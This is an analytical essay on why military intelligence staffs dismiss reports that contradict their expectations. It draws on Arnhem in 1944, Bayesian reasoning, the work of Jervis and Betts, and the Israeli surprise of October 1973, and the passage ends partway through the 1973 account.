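# Why military and organisational staffs dismiss intelligence that contradicts their expectations

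## What it means for a staff to dismiss contrary intelligence

Contrary intelligence is a report or observation that counts against the view a staff currently holds. Military history has many cases in which a headquarters or an intelligence service explained away such a report before the event it pointed to took place. Writers on these failures often blame confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. That may well be right in some cases. But intelligence staffs also have to sort through masses of irrelevant reports, deal with opponents who try to mislead them, and serve commanders who have their own plans. Any of these can cause a staff to miss a good warning even when no one is biased.

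### The photographs at Arnhem

One of the best-known cases comes from the Netherlands in September 1944. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the British 21st Army Group, planned to drop three airborne divisions along a line of river bridges, the furthest at Arnhem, and send an army over them into Germany. Major Brian Urquhart, the 25-year-old chief intelligence officer of the British Airborne Corps, thought the plan unsound. A few days before the drop, he showed his commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, aerial photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. In Jon Diamond's version, from a magazine profile of Urquhart, Browning replied that the tanks were "probably not serviceable at any rate". On 15 September the corps medical officer diagnosed Urquhart with "acute nervous strain and exhaustion" and sent him on leave. The operation, Market Garden, began two days later, and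 at Arnhem the Germans effectively destroyed the British 1st Airborne Division.

Much of this rests on Urquhart's memory. *Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a study from the Royal Air Force's historical branch, checks his account against the surviving records. In a 1967 interview for Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far*, Urquhart said he had received low-level photographs from an aircraft whose main task was to look for V-2 rocket launchers. In his 1987 memoirs, however, he said he had asked for the flight himself to convince Browning. No squadron record matches either version of the low-level flight. But a high-altitude photograph, taken from a Spitfire on 12 September and found in a Dutch university's collection in 2014, shows tanks parked in a wood a few miles north of Arnhem. Another officer, Major Anthony Hibbert, remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks under trees at about that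 date. So the photographs were real, and Urquhart very probably had them. But Urquhart was Ryan's only source for the conversation with Browning.

The tanks in the photographs were old models with short guns. Ritchie concludes that they probably belonged to a training regiment that was about to leave for the south, where American paratroopers met its tanks on the first day of the operation. If Browning did say that they were not serviceable, he was closer to the truth about these tanks than the legend suggests. The formation that mattered at Arnhem was II SS Panzer Corps, two armoured divisions that had lost most of their strength in Normandy. The Allies knew from decrypted German signals of 5 and 6 September that it had orders to rest and refit in the area. Max Hastings, reviewing a history of the battle in The New York Review of Books, calls the photographs redundant for that reason.

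The commanders did respond to the decrypts. On 7 September, when the plan used a single airborne division, Browning himself told senior officers of the 1st Airborne Division about the panzer corps. Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, whose Second Army was to make the ground advance, became convinced that the Germans meant to hold Arnhem and proposed a different crossing. Montgomery kept Arnhem, but the two men agreed to enlarge the airborne force to three divisions. Because they tripled the force in response to the warning, they did not dismiss it in the ordinary sense, though they may still have misjudged its significance.

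### How a report reaches a commander

A staff is the group of officers who work for a commander without leading troops themselves. They gather information, draft plans and turn decisions into orders. The intelligence branch's job is to tell the commander what the enemy has and is likely to do with it.

The flight of 12 September shows how an intelligence report was first produced. Airborne Corps intelligence asked for coverage of Arnhem and Nijmegen. A joint committee met twice a day to weigh such requests against all the others, and the hunt for V-2 launchers was taking up much of the available flying. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Brian Fuge, returned with 942 frames. According to Ritchie's reconstruction of the normal routine, interpreters at the airfield checked the negatives for anything urgent and sent a first report by teleprinter, usually within an hour of receiving the pictures. A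 surviving log shows that the report on Fuge's flight mentioned Deelen, the airfield beside the wood. The report itself is lost, so nobody can be certain that it mentioned tanks.

After collection and a first reading, someone has to judge how far to trust the source, how likely the content is, and how it fits with what prisoners, agents and decrypts have supplied. The staff then combines many evaluated reports into an estimate, a statement about the enemy's strength and intentions that goes beyond any single item. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, stresses in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) that analysts are most useful where the facts leave gaps, and that there they must rely on assumptions that may be wrong. The estimate goes to the commander, who decides, and in a shorter form to the subordinates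 who will carry out the decision.

Urquhart had limited control over the estimate of German forces at Arnhem. The airborne headquarters were in England and depended heavily on 21st Army Group and Second Army, both in Belgium, for their picture of the enemy. The headquarters that received his photographs therefore took its view of the Germans from the more senior headquarters that had written the plan.

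Staffs discard material at every stage. Hundreds of frames become one teleprinter message, and a week of messages becomes a paragraph. A staff that passed everything upward would be useless, so if a report is left out, that alone does not show that anyone did anything wrong.

### Five ways for a report to fail

The Arnhem records contain an example, or at least a probable one, of each of the main ways in which a report can fail.

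The people who handle contrary intelligence may not notice what it contains. A Spitfire had already photographed the same wood on 6 September, on a flight that produced more than 900 other frames, and Ritchie can make out shapes that resemble the tanks seen later, probably under covers. Another flight passed over late in the afternoon of 10 September, when the shadow of the trees hid most of the track. Researchers have found no interpretation report for either flight. Someone may have spotted the vehicles, but they would have been difficult to see in the pictures.

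A staff may notice contrary intelligence and not believe it. Between 11 and 13 September 1944, the Dutch resistance reported that parts of the 9th SS Panzer Division were in Arnhem. The intelligence staff at 21st Army Group read these reports and considered them possibly accurate but far from certain.

A staff may accept intelligence as accurate but interpret it so that it changes nothing. Nobody at 21st Army Group doubted that the Germans had ordered the panzer corps to the Arnhem area. The staff reasoned that the divisions might not have got there in the chaotic retreat, and that if they had, they were too worn down to do much harm. The 1st Airborne Division's intelligence summary of 14 September went further, arguing that the Germans were so short of men that every able-bodied soldier must be at the front, and that the barracks in and around Arnhem were therefore unlikely to hold fighting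 troops. Here intelligence staff interpreted particular evidence to fit a general belief that the enemy was beaten. Brigadier Edgar Williams, Montgomery's head of intelligence, held to his view even after Allied troops had fought the panzer corps, insisting that the 9th SS "cannot be in a very formidable state".

A report can also fail to reach the people who need it. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to take the Arnhem bridge, told an official historian after the war that Browning had mentioned the panzer corps when briefing an earlier version of the plan. Later briefings left it out, and Lathbury "certainly never considered it" in his own planning. Offices lose warnings through editing, too. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis recalls a CIA analyst who argued in a draft, months before the Berlin Wall fell, that German reunification was again a live question. His colleagues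 each asked for small, well-meant changes, and a senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the paper's key judgments, so a reader would have had to search for it.

A commander may also believe the report and carry on regardless. From 5 September, air photographs showed the German 15th Army escaping across the Scheldt estuary by ferry and landing craft. About 100,000 men got away, and at least three of their divisions later fought against Market Garden. British intelligence officers acknowledged that the offensive might run into these troops, but Ritchie finds that this had no tangible influence on the plan.

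Disbelief and reinterpretation are the obvious candidates for confirmation bias, because in both someone gives evidence less weight, or another meaning, because of what he already thought. An analyst can miss a shape in a photograph simply because there are tree shadows and 900 frames to examine, although a staff that searches only where it expects to find something will also miss things. A warning may drop out of a briefing because of secrecy, haste, or reluctance to annoy a superior. A commander who believes a warning and goes ahead may have weighed the risk and accepted it, wisely or not. Saying that the Allies "ignored" the intelligence on Arnhem does not distinguish between these cases.

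### Bias, assimilation, noise and hindsight

Davis describes confirmation bias as analysts' tendency to see information that supports their view more vividly and to discount the significance of information that contradicts it. The term comes from psychology, where it is based on laboratory experiments. Analysts can have this bias without being dishonest. Davis distinguishes it from distortions caused by ideology or political preference, and he repeats another observer's comparison of it to an optical illusion, which people still see after reading the label.

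Davis also thinks that experts are especially prone to this error. A specialist works with what he calls a mind-set, a model of how a country or issue usually behaves. It helps the specialist finish assessments on time, and it is usually right because things usually carry on as before. But it also makes the specialist slow to accept evidence of a break. In August 1978, five months before revolution drove out the shah, the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The analyst had covered Iran for more than twenty years and spoke Farsi.

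Assimilation, a narrower term, means reading a contrary or ambiguous item so that it fits the existing belief, as the 14 September summary did with the barracks. Whether this is a mistake depends on the belief and the item. An officer would also have been assimilating, but correctly, if he had seen old tanks without camouflage in a known training area and concluded from his general view of the German army that they were not a front-line unit.

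Signals are the items that point to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading items that arrive with them. Nobody can confidently tell them apart at the time. Air photographs showed anti-aircraft guns multiplying around Arnhem and Nijmegen, and both Browning and the RAF's air transport commander feared that the Germans had learned of the operation. Ritchie shows from Luftwaffe records that the Germans were instead protecting the supply routes behind a new defensive line. The tanks Fuge photographed in the wood were a weak signal too, since they had probably left by the end of that day.

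Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Davis adds that critics looking back overestimate how well they would have done. Hardly any German tanks were in the Arnhem area on the day of the landings, and armour did not appear there in force until two days later, but anyone who knows how the battle ended will find it hard not to see a photograph of tanks as proof. Ritchie thinks that the Germans' speed in assembling scratch units probably did more than anything else to defeat the operation, and that no one could have predicted that speed from the intelligence.

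A more accurate estimate existed on paper before the battle, so the case does not rest on hindsight alone. As early as 6 September the airborne division's staff expected to meet the equivalent of a German division around Arnhem and Nijmegen. Between then and 13 September, the airborne army's head of intelligence visited the headquarters in Belgium and found a marked tendency to play such reports down. On 13 September a summary within the division still warned of some 10,000 troops to the north, perhaps "a battle-scarred Pz Div or two reforming", but the next day's summary announced "a more optimistic estimate". No new evidence about Arnhem itself seems to explain so large a change. The optimists pointed mainly to German units identified at the front, 70 miles to the south.

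### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation to confirmation bias is noise, meaning that the true reports lay among many others that pointed elsewhere. In that case, even a fair reader could have gone wrong. Testing this requires examining everything the staff had at the time, including the items that later turned out to mean nothing, and histories of famous failures do not always cover all of that material.

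The enemy may also have caused the error by planting evidence for the wrong view or hiding evidence for the right one. The staff then reasons correctly from misleading or incomplete evidence. Concealment played some part at Arnhem. The Germans had become very good at camouflage and dispersal, and tactical flights over the town revealed little apart from anti-aircraft guns.

Earlier false alarms give a staff a reason, sometimes a good one, to discount the next warning from the same source. A staff can similarly discount a person who warns them repeatedly. Diamond reports that members of Browning's staff thought Urquhart almost too zealous, and that his repeated warnings irritated them. By the time he had photographs to show, they may no longer have treated his alarm as evidence of anything.

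In a hierarchy, the organisation may go by rank even when every individual reads the evidence well. Davis uses the term "boss think" for senior people acting as if they owned the framework for interpreting an issue, and he offers himself as an example. As the national intelligence officer for Latin America, he held up a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his own view of a country, and he soon turned out to be wrong. Urquhart came to see his own case in much the same way, saying later that it was "inconceivable" that one young and inexperienced officer could have changed so large a plan.

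Pressure from decision-makers is the hardest explanation to tell apart from bias. Montgomery was set on Arnhem, and his intelligence staff knew it. When Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, proposed putting a second airborne division there, Montgomery, as Smith recalled, "ridiculed the idea". In the essay in Bruce, Davis gives a parallel from 1962, when the drafters of the American estimate on Soviet forces in Cuba knew that President Kennedy would welcome a conclusion that played down the threat. Analysts in this position usually admit to the pressure but deny that it affected them. Davis believes that it often does affect them without their noticing. If so, the pressure acts by biasing how they read the evidence, and the two explanations describe the same process.

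Comparing how people with less invested in the plan read the same reports can help explain why a staff dismissed them. At Arnhem, Smith's concern came from Major General Kenneth Strong, Eisenhower's head of intelligence, who took the reports of the panzer divisions seriously. This is evidence that noise was not the whole explanation, since a competent reader could recognise the warning at the time. It does not show whether Montgomery's staff had deceived themselves or were accommodating him, and it may never be possible to tell from the files.

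Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Probability theory can show when a person ought to discount a report that contradicts a well-supported belief. Inquiries and archives establish who had which report and what they wrote about it, but seldom what they thought, and they deal mostly with failures. Laboratory experiments can isolate biased reading from other causes, though usually with volunteers who have nothing at stake. Tests on working analysts are closer to real intelligence work. Organisational case studies trace how a warning passes from person to person, and how people settle on an account of what is happening and act on it, a process called sensemaking. Experiments on people who judge the output of machines, and reports of incidents in which people explained away a machine's warning, can show whether the same habits appear when the unwelcome report does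 not come from a colleague. Davis, who takes most of his examples from his own career and his colleagues', writes that "analysis by anecdote" is no substitute for systematic surveys or controlled experiments.

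## Theory: when rejecting a contrary report is reasonable, and when it is not

A staff that revised its estimate after every contrary report would be of little use to its commander. Staffs need some scepticism about contrary intelligence, but it is hard to know how much. In simple cases, they can calculate this using probability theory.

### How far a report should move an estimate

The calculation needs two numbers. The prior is the probability that the staff gives to a hypothesis, such as an imminent attack, before a new report arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

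odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a staff puts the chance of an attack at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Reports then come in, each eight times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each independent report multiplies the odds by eight.

| Independent reports | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 8 to 19 | 30% |
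| Two | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| Three | 512 to 19 | 96% |

An officer who has read one of these reports is right to think that an attack will probably still not come, but he should raise his estimate above 5%. By the third report, he should be nearly certain of an attack.

This works only if the reports are independent. If three agents have all repeated what one informant told them, the second and third reports would have arrived whether or not the informant was right. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the figure stays at 30%. The same applies to reassuring evidence. The airborne headquarters in England took much of its picture of the Germans from Montgomery's staff, so their agreement that the enemy was weak was little extra evidence.

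### Doubtful sources, planted reports and the double count

A warning has a likelihood ratio of eight if, for example, its source would send it 40% of the time when an attack was coming and 5% of the time when one was not. Suppose the staff thinks there is an even chance that the source has no real access and only passes on rumours, in which case he would send the warning 20% of the time whether or not an attack was coming. Averaging the two possibilities gives 30% if an attack is coming and 12.5% if it is not. The ratio falls from 8 to 2.4, and the warning raises the probability of an attack from 5% to only 11%.

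Suspicion of deception has a similar effect. An enemy with no plan to attack might plant a warning to draw troops away from somewhere else. If this raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to 15%, the ratio falls to 40 to 15, or about 2.7, and a warning raises the probability of an attack only to 12%. But an enemy who is about to attack also has reason to plant reassuring reports. If he can arrange a reassuring sign just as easily before an attack as at any other time, that sign has a ratio of 1 and should not reassure anyone. It is therefore inconsistent for a staff to suspect deception only in warnings.

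An unlikely claim should also make the staff trust its source less. In the example of the doubtful source, the chance that he has real access drops from 50% to about 25% once he has sent his warning, because attacks are rare and a rumour-monger raises more false alarms. The 11% probability of an attack already includes this loss of trust. If the staff repeats the calculation starting from 25%, the ratio shrinks to about 1.5 and the probability of an attack falls to 7.5%. The low prior has then counted against the report twice, once in judging the source and once in judging the claim. An analyst makes the same mistake without numbers when he argues that a source must be poor because the source predicts an attack, and that an attack is unlikely anyway. A staff can avoid this by rating the source on his access and past record before considering his report.

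*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes a closely related mistake. A teacher can reasonably use what he knows about a student to interpret an unclear exam answer, but if he then treats the grade as fresh evidence of the student's ability, he is counting his own opinion as evidence. The paper quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child but immediately explained the case by his own theory, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had presumably now become "thousand-and-one-fold". An intelligence staff makes much the same mistake when it explains away a warning and then adds that warning to the source's list of false alarms.

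### How misreading can entrench an error

Rabin and Schrag also built a mathematical model of confirmation bias. A person must decide between two hypotheses that he initially thinks equally likely. He then receives a long series of signals, each pointing to the true hypothesis with probability θ (theta), a number between 0.5 and 1. Once he leans towards one hypothesis, there is a probability q that he misreads a signal against his current view as support for it. He always reads supporting signals correctly, does not know that he misreads any, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

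Take signals that are 60% accurate and a person who misreads half of the contrary ones. If he currently holds the false belief, 40% of the signals support it anyway, since that is how often signals are wrong. The other 60% contradict it, but he misreads half of them, which adds another 30%. He therefore perceives support for his false belief 70% of the time:

(1 − θ) + qθ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

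On average, then, more evidence makes him surer of his mistake when the perceived support exceeds one half, that is, when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ). For signals that are 60% accurate, q must exceed 1/6.

An unbiased person who received an endless series of such signals would always end up believing the truth. Rabin and Schrag calculate that the biased person in this example has a 34% chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis. If he starts 60% confident in that hypothesis, the chance is 72%.

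Better evidence protects against this, up to a point. When signals are 75% accurate, a person has to misread more than a third of the contrary ones before the error reinforces itself. At 55% accuracy, that threshold falls to one in eleven, and it approaches zero as accuracy approaches that of a coin toss. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is often very weak, so a small bias may do more damage in judging intentions than in counting tanks.

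The model also implies that a biased person's best guess is still right more often than not, so a staff with a good record may still be biased. It further implies that someone who has only just changed his mind tends to be less confident in his new view than he should be, because he spent a long time misreading the evidence for it. An officer who is late to expect an attack should probably be more confident that it is coming than he feels.

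Rabin and Schrag's model is simplified. Their q stays the same however strongly the person believes, although they expect that in reality it would grow with the strength of the belief. They also assume that he takes contrary evidence as support, when he might merely overlook it. They think overlooking it would give similar results, but only if the bias were stronger. If signals are right 60% of the time, he would have to overlook more than a third of the contrary ones. The model also has a fixed truth and a single person, whereas an enemy can change his plans, and members of a staff may correct each other or copy each other's mistakes.

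The size of q in a real headquarters has to be estimated from evidence. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found support for the general idea that people use unclear signals to reinforce what they already believe. But their participants were choosing between advisers and had no staff or commander to answer to.

### When to act on an improbable warning

A staff may judge a warning improbable, be right about that, and still be wrong to ignore it. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, for instance of calling up reservists for nothing. Let L be the loss that a commander avoids by acting on a true warning, after subtracting what the action itself costs. If the probability of an attack is p, acting brings a gain of L with probability p and a cost of C with probability 1 − p. On average it is worth acting when

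pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If acting on a true warning avoids nine times the loss a false alarm causes, the commander should act on any probability of attack above 10%. The single good report in the first example takes the probability to 30%, so he should act, although an attack is still unlikely. The report from the doubtful source puts the probability at 11%, which is just enough. The staff that counts its prior twice arrives at 7.5%, so it does not act.

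Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. People brought him predictions of war every year, and he always denied them. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." Few forecasters are right as often, but his two mistakes were presumably the world wars.

A false alarm brings the expense of mobilisation and may also lead people to doubt the officer's next warning, as Israel's chief of staff found in October 1973 after an alarm that May. A correct warning can look like a false alarm. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker who sees that he has lost surprise may call off his plan, which then discredits the analysts who predicted the attack. A staff that counts such cases as errors will set its threshold for alarm too high.

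The threshold is different for every measure. Another reconnaissance flight takes few resources and may be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, when a general mobilisation would be absurd. The commander usually has to judge whether a measure is worthwhile, and he needs the staff's probability to do it. The staff makes that decision for him if it writes "unlikely" when it means "not worth acting on".

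### Jervis: fitting facts to theories

The calculations so far have assumed that the staff knows what a report means. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers rarely know this without a theory. He developed the argument in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

Jervis observes that statesmen tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident of their view. He argues that this is not necessarily irrational. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can look identical to an observer using one eye, and we would not accuse him of distortion if he guessed wrong. Evidence about another state's intentions is usually just as ambiguous, and the other state may also be trying to deceive.

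A theory that has explained a great deal should also not be abandoned at the first fact that contradicts it. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He assumed that he had made an error, crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. He had seen Neptune, which nobody had yet discovered. Jervis is reluctant to condemn him, because a scientist who pursued every stray observation would make no progress. "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much," he writes. In Bayesian terms, Lalande had a strong prior that stars do not move, and observational errors were common enough to keep the likelihood ratio low.

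Jervis thinks that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain handled evidence about Hitler in much the same way, although Churchill was right about him and Chamberlain was wrong. Each fitted every ambiguous item into the view he already held. If so, we cannot tell whether someone had an open mind just from whether he turned out to be right.

He still thinks decision-makers are more likely to hold a view too long than to give it up too soon. He is also suspicious when beliefs with no logical connection all support the same policy. In the winter of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought that giving in would be disastrous also tended to think Moscow would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought the concession tolerable expected Moscow to fight. The base's value to Finland had little bearing on whether the Soviets were bluffing, so people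 probably paired these beliefs partly for psychological reasons, since doing so spared both sides a painful choice.

One reply to Jervis is that his argument justifies giving a contrary report less weight, but never justifies giving it none. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly discusses a puzzle he traces to Saul Kripke. If I have good reason to believe something, I also have good reason to believe that any evidence against it is misleading, so it seems I may ignore such evidence when it turns up. Kelly adopts Gilbert Harman's answer, which is that the new evidence may itself remove my good reason for the belief. A staff that was entitled to its view before a contrary report arrived may therefore no longer be entitled to it afterwards.

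Kelly also raises a harder case. In experiments, people usually study unwelcome evidence more closely than evidence they like, and so they find more faults in it. These faults may be real, as when an officer spends an hour on a contrary report and finds that its dates do not match. But if he accepts supporting reports after a glance, he will miss their faults, and his estimate will be biased even though he correctly judged every report he examined closely.

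Jervis did not regard all theory-driven perception as sound reasoning. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, forty years after the book, he includes confirmation bias and premature closure among the effects of theory-driven perception and says that it "undermines standard Bayesianism" (CEU, *Public lecture by Robert Jervis*).

### Betts: why failures are inevitable

Betts argues more broadly that no reform can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people's judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster weaken with time. He attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts who fail to notice the relevant data.

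The earlier numbers show why even an unbiased staff will fail. If the chance of an attack is 5% on each of 1,000 occasions, there will be about 50 attacks. A good source who warns of 40% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other occasions will warn of 20 attacks, miss 30 and raise about 48 false alarms. A commander who acts on every warning will respond to false alarms more than twice as often as to real attacks, and most attacks will still surprise him. He could catch more of them by acting on weaker evidence, but he would also respond to more false alarms.

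Betts thinks the usual remedies have the same problem. Assuming the worst, for example, multiplies false alarms. Multiple advocacy, in which a leader hears several competing views, strengthens bad arguments along with good ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between experts who disagree. The lessons of past failures also conflict. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis, whereas the failure of October 1973 was largely the reverse. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts wants policymakers to accept that disasters will occasionally happen.

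Betts's argument does not mean that any particular disaster was unavoidable. In the example, 30 of the 50 attacks came without a warning, and nobody could reasonably blame the staff for those. But if the staff explained away the warnings that came before the other 20, it would add failures that better reasoning could have prevented, and Betts's argument is no excuse for them.

A list of famous failures also gives a poor idea of how often warning works. Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successes may go unnoticed even within the government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Betts's case does not depend on such a list, but it can seem stronger than it is to readers who remember many disasters.

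Betts and Jervis also disagree about the practical value of a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue the unpopular case. Betts counts this among the remedies that create new problems, while Jervis recommends it, preferably using a person who really believes the case. His example is the Soviet ships that sailed to Cuba with unusually large hatches, riding high in the water. This suggested a bulky but light cargo, which was unlikely to be anything but missiles. He thinks only someone out to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice. He accepts that devil's advocates use up resources and increase dissension. Whether they are worth having depends on how often they turn out to be right, which cannot be worked out from theory.

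### Telling bias from sound scepticism

To accuse a staff of bias, a reviewer needs some idea of the weight that the report deserved. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) stresses the importance of an optimal model in measuring bias. *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* (Bullock, 2007) concludes that Bayes' rule, the obvious candidate, is too flexible to serve as a standard of rationality, because some version of it is consistent with selective perception, polarised attitudes and enduring disagreement. A defender of the staff can always choose a likelihood ratio low enough to make the dismissal look reasonable. Comparing the staff's judgements with one another is therefore more useful than comparing them with a reviewer's opinion of the right answer.

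The simplest comparison is to ask whether the staff would have doubted the same source, with the same access, if he had reported the opposite. Montgomery's staff was reasonable to be cautious about the Dutch resistance's reports from Arnhem if it was equally cautious about resistance reports of German weakness. A staff should also look as hard for faults in welcome reports as in unwelcome ones.

A staff can also check whether the order of the reports is shaping its judgement by asking what it would now think if this week's warning had arrived before last month's reassurance. Kelly imagines two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. Someone who believes whichever he happens to consult first, and dismisses the other, is letting chance decide what he believes. Sometimes the order does carry information, for instance if the enemy learned of a leak and planted the second report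 in response, but then the staff should be able to explain why the order matters.

The change in a staff's estimate also shows how much weight it gave a warning. Moving from 5% to 6% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, meaning that the staff thinks the warning almost as likely to arrive when no attack is coming as when one is. It should be able to explain why. This check is especially useful when reports come in one at a time. Jervis expects people to fit contradictory information into their existing views more easily when it arrives in small pieces, because each piece seems too minor to matter. A staff that returned to 5% after each of the three independent reports in the first example would never get above 30%, although together they justify 96%. An estimate can also move too much, as the 1st Airborne Division's seems to have done between 13 and 14 September 1944.

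Jervis proposes that decision-makers write down in advance what would count for and against their view. A sceptic with good reasons should be able to name some observation that would change his mind. If he cannot, or if he finds a new way to explain away each such observation, he is protecting his view from the evidence.

The probability that the enemy has tanks in a town does not depend on how much would be lost by calling off an operation there. If a staff lowers its estimate of the danger as the operation approaches, and the reports have not changed, it is responding to something other than evidence.

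## Inquiries into two Israeli surprises: 1973 and 2023

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence did not expect a war until Egypt obtained long-range strike aircraft or missiles that could hit targets deep inside Israel. On 6 October, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked without these weapons, and Syria attacked at the same time. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, surprised the same intelligence service by carrying out a detailed plan that the service had obtained more than a year earlier.

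The evidence on 1973 is much better than the evidence on 2023. After the 1973 war, the Israeli government appointed a state commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, which heard testimony from the officers involved. Historians can now read many of the testimonies and some of the original intelligence papers. Nobody has held a comparable inquiry into 2023. The army has investigated itself several times, but much of the detail about how it handled Hamas's plan comes from journalists' accounts of unpublished inquiries.

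### What Egypt was thought to need

The assumption behind the 1973 failure, which Israelis call the Conception, was that Egypt would not start a war until it had advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc to offset the superiority of Israel's air force. It also included the belief that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Under this assumption, even an alarming build-up in Syria did not point to war as long as Egypt was not expected to attack.

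Military Intelligence had reliable sources for this view, which for some years described Egyptian thinking correctly. President Anwar Sadat also seemed to confirm it several times by threatening war and then doing nothing. But Military Intelligence assumed that Egypt meant to reconquer much of Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967. During 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold some ground under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), he thought that holding territory for even a few days would bring in the superpowers and force both sides to negotiate. He already had the weapons for this smaller war, so Israel could no longer rely on the sign it was watching for.

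Zvi Zamir, who then headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said that he had passed on information about Sadat's new strategy. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, denied it. If Zeira was right, his analysts never had this evidence and so cannot have misread it.

Israeli estimates of Egypt's capabilities and intentions also reinforced each other. Chorev (1996), in *Surprise Attack*, describes how Israelis took little notice of Sadat's threats because they thought his army could not attack successfully across the canal. On 17 September 1973 Zeira told the General Staff that the Arabs could not go to war for the moment because of Israel's air superiority. Military Intelligence did not expect them to be ready before 1975, and in July the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had predicted that there would be no general war for ten years.

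Zeira had also promised the General Staff enough warning of an attack for an orderly call-up. The promise mattered because most of the Israeli army consisted of reservists and its plans assumed more than 48 hours' notice. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute guarantee, and Chorev adds that nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check it. Commanders who relied on it could take Zeira's silence as evidence that they were safe, even though he might simply not have been convinced that an attack was coming.

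### The false alarm of spring 1973

In April and May 1973 several sources, including a well-placed Egyptian, warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, ordered expensive preparations. No attack came, and historians still disagree about whether Sadat postponed a real attack or was bluffing.

The absence of war in May 1973 raised Zeira's standing and made Elazar warier of raising another alarm, but it was weak evidence about which of them understood Egypt better. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of war that month at 10% and Elazar had put it at 40%. The probability of a quiet month would then have been 90% on Zeira's estimate and 60% on Elazar's, so the outcome favoured Zeira's by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If Sadat had in fact postponed an attack, Elazar's estimate may have been the better one.

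### The warnings of September and October 1973

Syria massed forces opposite the Golan Heights in September, after Israeli fighters shot down a dozen of its aircraft on the 13th. Analysts thought Syria feared an Israeli attack or was planning a limited reprisal. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack, and that he doubted it would act alone. Military Intelligence replied, in effect, with the second half of the Conception, that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Dayan and Elazar treated the warning as a reason for local caution and sent extra tanks to the Golan, but they did not revise their view of the chance of war.

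Egypt announced an exercise along the canal starting on 1 October, and Israeli analysts accepted this as the explanation for the troops, bridging equipment and ammunition arriving there. Egypt had held large exercises before, and it was using this one as cover. An exercise and an attack would look alike for most of the preparation, so the build-up alone was weak evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Among the details that fitted an exercise badly was Israel's discovery that Egyptian soldiers had received permission to break the Ramadan fast. Chorev notes that Egypt chose October partly because of Ramadan, hoping Israel would think no Muslim country would start a war then.

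Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, argued in memoranda of 1 and 3 October 1973 that Egypt's build-up might be preparation for a real attack, with the exercise as camouflage. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, held both memoranda back because they contradicted headquarters' judgement that the Egyptians were only exercising. Nobody at headquarters therefore had the chance to consider the warning, and Zeira, the head of military intelligence, did not learn of the memoranda until after the war.

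During the night of 4 to 5 October, Israeli listeners picked up signs that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from Syria. This was much stronger evidence than the troop movements, because Moscow had no reason to fly out wives and children at short notice for an exercise. Israeli officials considered whether the Soviets had quarrelled with Syria, as they had with Egypt the year before, or feared an Israeli attack. Zeira later testified that the report had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he kept to his estimate.

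On 5 October 1973, the research department of Israeli military intelligence set out the signs of offensive preparation along the canal in a long summary. It still called war improbable because nothing suggested that Egypt had changed its own view of the balance of forces. This is an unusually plain case of assimilation, in which the department described the contrary evidence accurately but interpreted it to fit its old assumption. Dayan meanwhile approved the highest state of alert for the regular army and the air force but did not call up the reserves.

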